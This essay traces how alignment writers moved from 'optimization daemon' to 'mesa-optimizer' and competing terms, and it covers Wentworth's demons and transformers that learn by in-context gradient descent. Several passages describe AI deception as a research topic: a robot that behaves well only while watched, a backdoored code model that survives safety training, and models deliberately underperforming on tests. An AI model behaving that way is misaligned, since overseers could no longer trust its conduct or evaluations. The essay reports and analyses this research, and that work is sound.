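Nobody seems to have counted how often writers used "optimization daemon" or "mesa-optimizer" each year, so the evidence consists of dated examples. On the alignment forums, "mesa-optimizer" replaced the older word as the general term within a few years, though "demon" survived in some special uses. In machine learning papers, "mesa-optimizer" now competes with terms that apply whether or not a model searches internally.

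### A wiki entry under two names

The "Optimization daemons" entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much alignment research, became *Mesa-Optimization* in stages. An editor, Ruben Bloom, first cut most of the old text and wrote that humans were "arguably" a mesa-optimizer that arose from evolution. Bloom then restored much of the old text, which left both terms in neighbouring sentences. The entry called humans "optimization daemons of natural selection" but said that an AGI that exerted optimization pressure might produce "mesa-optimizers that break alignment". Rob Bensinger then noticed that the entry had no link to *Risks from Learned Optimization* and rewrote it in the paper's terms. The new version called humans mesa-optimizers and described the danger as coming from a base optimizer such as gradient descent, rather than from an AGI. The current entry mentions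 "Inner Optimizer" and "Optimization Daemons" only as earlier names for the concept.

Readers didn't all adopt the same word. One later review of Christiano's *Open question* still praised its distinction between upstream and downstream daemons. Another described the post's subject as "what are now called 'inner optimisers'", a name that Hubinger and colleagues had tried and given up.

Scott Alexander introduced the new word to a wider public on 11 April 2022, in the Astral Codex Ten post that explained the prefix "mesa". He wanted to popularize obscure parts of alignment, and started from a meme about deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers that Yudkowsky had retweeted. The post never uses the word "daemon". Its first example is evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues had reduced to an illustration. In that example, evolution gave people hunger, and Alexander's brain worked out that eating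 cheese from the fridge would satisfy it.

Alexander illustrates deceptive alignment with a robot that should put strawberries in a metal bucket but has learned to throw them at the brightest thing nearby. If tested at night beside a streetlight, a robot with only reflexes would reveal the mistake by throwing strawberries at the light, but a clever mesa-optimizer might keep putting them in the bucket until nobody was watching. Alexander adds that, as far as anyone knew in 2022, no full mesa-optimizers existed.

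### What "demon" still describes

In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used the older word, "demon", for something that "mesa-optimizer" doesn't cover. Wentworth pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hilly surface, with random jolts that can carry it over small bumps. The ball responds only to the ground beside it, so a bump can hide a steep drop on the far side. Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions, and whichever one prevails keeps affecting its path. Over time, the ball tends to end up among features that strongly control its path, such as high walls on either side of an almost level track. These features last because they keep the ball away from lower ground. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon.

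Wentworth's real-world examples include the origin of life. Chemical systems tend towards states with less free energy, the energy available to do work, but barriers can hold them back. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower these barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves, and natural selection followed. Another example is a gene that makes itself more likely to be inherited by producing more sons, and so spreads until the species runs out of females. One reader doubted this, because a shortage of females should favour daughters, but then found that the gene can spread if it is on the Y chromosome, which only sons inherit.

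When a reader asked whether demons had to be intelligent, Wentworth was agnostic and explained how the idea related to *Risks from Learned Optimization*. An imperfect search gives rise to a second optimizer, which then produces the demons. In the chemical example, the second optimizer is evolution, and the demons are cells and enzymes. Wentworth expected the 2019 paper to describe the relationship between evolution and the cells fairly well. The new and "scary" point was that the second optimizer consistently works against the first. Chemistry runs free energy down, while evolution often favours organisms that conserve it. By contrast, gradient descent selects a mesa-optimizer because it scores well, and the two may even have the same objective.

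The same reader asked how a demon differed from an ordinary pit in which a search gets stuck. Wentworth answered that bumps compete to steer the ball, whereas a pit is simply in its way. Another commenter pointed out that a training algorithm can go back to a saved checkpoint or restart from a random position, so a demon could waste its time but couldn't trap it forever. The commenter contrasted this with an agent in the physical world, whose resources others can steal.

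Nine days after Wentworth's post, another LessWrong user published a toy model, "Tessellating Hills", to see whether demons would form in a simple function. Gradient descent, with some random noise, minimizes

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σⱼ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x)

The first term pulls the search steadily in the direction x₀. Each of the 16 "splotches" is a repeating pattern of hills made from random sine waves. The small number ε keeps them faint at first. Every pattern has its own coordinate, so the further the search moves along x₇, the stronger pattern 7 becomes. If pattern 7 has ridges that divert movement into x₇, it strengthens itself. In the published run, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other coordinates wandered. A self-reinforcing combination of patterns then took hold, and by about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a valley.

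The model's creator called it "pretty contrived" and said it gave little information about how common demons are. The model may not even show competition, which was Wentworth's reason for distinguishing demons from pits. A reader got similar behaviour with only one pattern of hills, which had nothing to compete with, so the search may just catch on the first suitable ridge it reaches.

Wentworth's imagery was soon confused with the older idea. In *Old post/writing on optimization daemons?* (2021), a LessWrong user tried to find an article, supposedly by Yudkowsky but actually by Wentworth, in which a daemon steers a model down narrow paths between high walls.

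"Demon" also kept its supernatural meaning. In a 2023 discussion of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a commenter chose "intentionally magical terminology" to show that nobody understood the phenomenon well, and compared it to writing "Here Be Dragons" on a map. The commenter used "demon" to mean a general intelligence that takes over a system from within. Another participant objected that this was not the standard meaning of "mesa-optimizer", since an optimizer can be as narrow as a chess engine, and that a different concept should have a different name. The first commenter replied that only the strong version was worth worrying about, and that by this standard no real examples of mesa-optimization existed yet. This defined "mesa-optimizer" as an agent that emerges inside the network, which Hubinger and colleagues had warned readers not to picture.

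"Daemon" may have given way to "malign" in discussions of Solomonoff induction, where Christiano had been most confident that daemons were a real problem. The 2026 list of topic tags on LessWrong includes "Malign Prior Arguments" but nothing for daemons. A prior is the weights a predictor gives to hypotheses before it sees any data, and it is malign if it gives influence to hypotheses containing agents that would manipulate the predictions. The tag list is slight evidence of a change, because the tag covers only ten posts and doesn't show which word they use.

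### "Mesa-optimizer" and its competitors

Judging by the same list, the 2019 paper's names for problems seem to have become more popular than its name for the system that causes them. In 2026, the tag "Inner Alignment" was on 433 posts, "Deceptive Alignment" on 384, and "Mesa-Optimization" on 163. These figures cover only tagged posts, not every use of the words.

One likely reason is that researchers can study deception without establishing that a model is an optimizer. In a December 2024 interview on AXRP, Hubinger described an experiment on what he called "deceptive instrumental alignment". He and others at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code if the year was 2023, but code with security holes if it was 2024. They gave some of the models examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process. They then applied safety training in the 2023 setting only. In the largest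 models, the 2024 behaviour survived, and the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove, whereas in the smallest models the reasoning made it easier to remove. The researchers did not need to find a search algorithm or a mesa-objective among the weights to measure any of this.

"Goal misgeneralization" is the closest competing term. It describes a system that remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, like the maze agent that walks to red objects. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines it by behaviour "as if in pursuit of the proxy goal", which could come from internal search or from a collection of heuristics. Researchers can therefore test for it by changing the environment and watching what the system does.

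The paper compares two ways of training. The usual one maximizes average reward across many environments, and environments where the proxy and the intended goal differ may be too rare to affect the average much. The alternative minimizes the worst expected regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the actual one, so a rare environment can still matter. In theory, goal misgeneralization can occur under the first method but not the second. In experiments on simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than the standard one, although they didn't always find the policy required by the theory.

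*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists mesa-optimization under "Goal Misgeneralization". Hubinger and colleagues had done the reverse in 2019, starting with the optimizer and then classifying the ways its goal could be wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026) has separate headings for goal misgeneralization and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal taken from its prompt or situation, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests. Scheming of this kind therefore doesn't require a mesa-objective acquired in training.

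"Scheming" has also drawn criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming to earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which a chimpanzee named Nim produced a "sentence" of 16 signs that only repeated a request for an orange. However, it cites goal misgeneralization as one of several problems that have a large literature.

A handful of papers can't show how often researchers choose each term, but "mesa-optimizer" is certainly still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which came out in November, teaches it with humans and evolution as the example. It also notes that mesa-optimizers could arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

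Some alignment researchers have doubts about the whole vocabulary. *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), by Alex Turner, lists "optimization daemon (yes that was a real name)" alongside "mesa objective" among the terms whose associations can distort people's thinking. Turner quotes an old memo about programmers who name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understands. The memo suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. On this view, dropping "daemon" didn't go far enough, because "objective" suggests that the network wants something. One commenter thought it better to criticize bad arguments than words, since careful people can use a suggestive term without being misled. Turner replied that the mistakes people made in conversation often matched the words they used, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games".

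In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers adapted their concepts too much for outsiders. An ontology here is the set of concepts a field uses to understand its subject. Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment belonged to the alignment ontology, while machine learning researchers were used to specifying goals through reward functions. Ngo had worked to make alignment concepts understandable to machine learning researchers, but now considers the effort largely a mistake because it was laborious, the objections often seemed nitpicky, and alignment researchers sometimes confused themselves by adapting their ideas.

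Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralization", which implies that there is a correct way to generalize and that the system missed it. But in the red-door maze, nothing in the training data makes "go to doors" more correct than "go to red things". Ngo considers this lack of a well-defined correct generalization more central to inner misalignment than the system's mistake. The objection is reasonable if we consider only the training data, but the designers know which goal they intended, and the 2025 paper measures the failure against that goal. Ngo concedes that machine learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise, and calls the post "rough reflections". He also doesn't want to keep today's alignment vocabulary as it is, and finds "scheming" too vague or confused to support clear thinking.

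### Optimizers inside transformers

"Mesa-optimization" has also acquired a technical sense that has little to do with dangerous goals. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that they do this by running a learning algorithm of their own, and borrowed the 2019 paper's word for such an algorithm.

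A more detailed study came from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences, where each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest case, a matrix W turned each item into the next, with some noise, and every sequence had its own random W. The network couldn't memorize W in training, so it had to work it out from the sequence in front of it. One way to do that is to look for the matrix Φ that best predicts the items so far, by reducing the error

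L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where sᵢ is the i-th item. This error is the mesa-objective. The base objective is the network's own prediction error over all the training sequences.

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can perform one step of gradient descent on L. When they trained such a layer, it learned to do almost exactly that. The evidence for full transformers is less direct. As the sequences grew longer, the errors of three- and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as the errors of the proposed algorithm did after three and seven steps. The researchers could also read the next item more accurately from the activity of deeper layers.

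This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce an optimization process that nobody designed. It is not evidence of conflicting goals, because the inner process predicts the sequence, which is what training rewarded. Whether the network meets the strict 2019 definition is also debatable, since it can compute a step that reduces L without representing L explicitly or comparing candidate matrices. Von Oswald and colleagues present the result as a toy model of the 2019 idea and call for more work outside their controlled setting.

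*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) brings the two senses together by asking whether in-context learning is due to mesa-optimization. It finds "overwhelming evidence" that transformers can solve simple learning tasks this way, but says nobody knows which mesa-objectives they can support.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) later built the optimizer into the network. Each "Mesa layer" uses a standard numerical solver to find the best answer to a similar fitting problem at every position in the text. Their largest models, with a billion parameters, predicted text about as well on average as a comparable transformer. On tests of recalling information from the input, however, they scored about 42%, compared with the transformer's 52%. They also needed more computation at run time than other recurrent networks.

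In 2023, the group chose "mesa-optimizer" to emphasize that the mechanism came from training. In MesaNet, training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves". In that respect, MesaNet resembles TreeQN, which has a built-in tree search.
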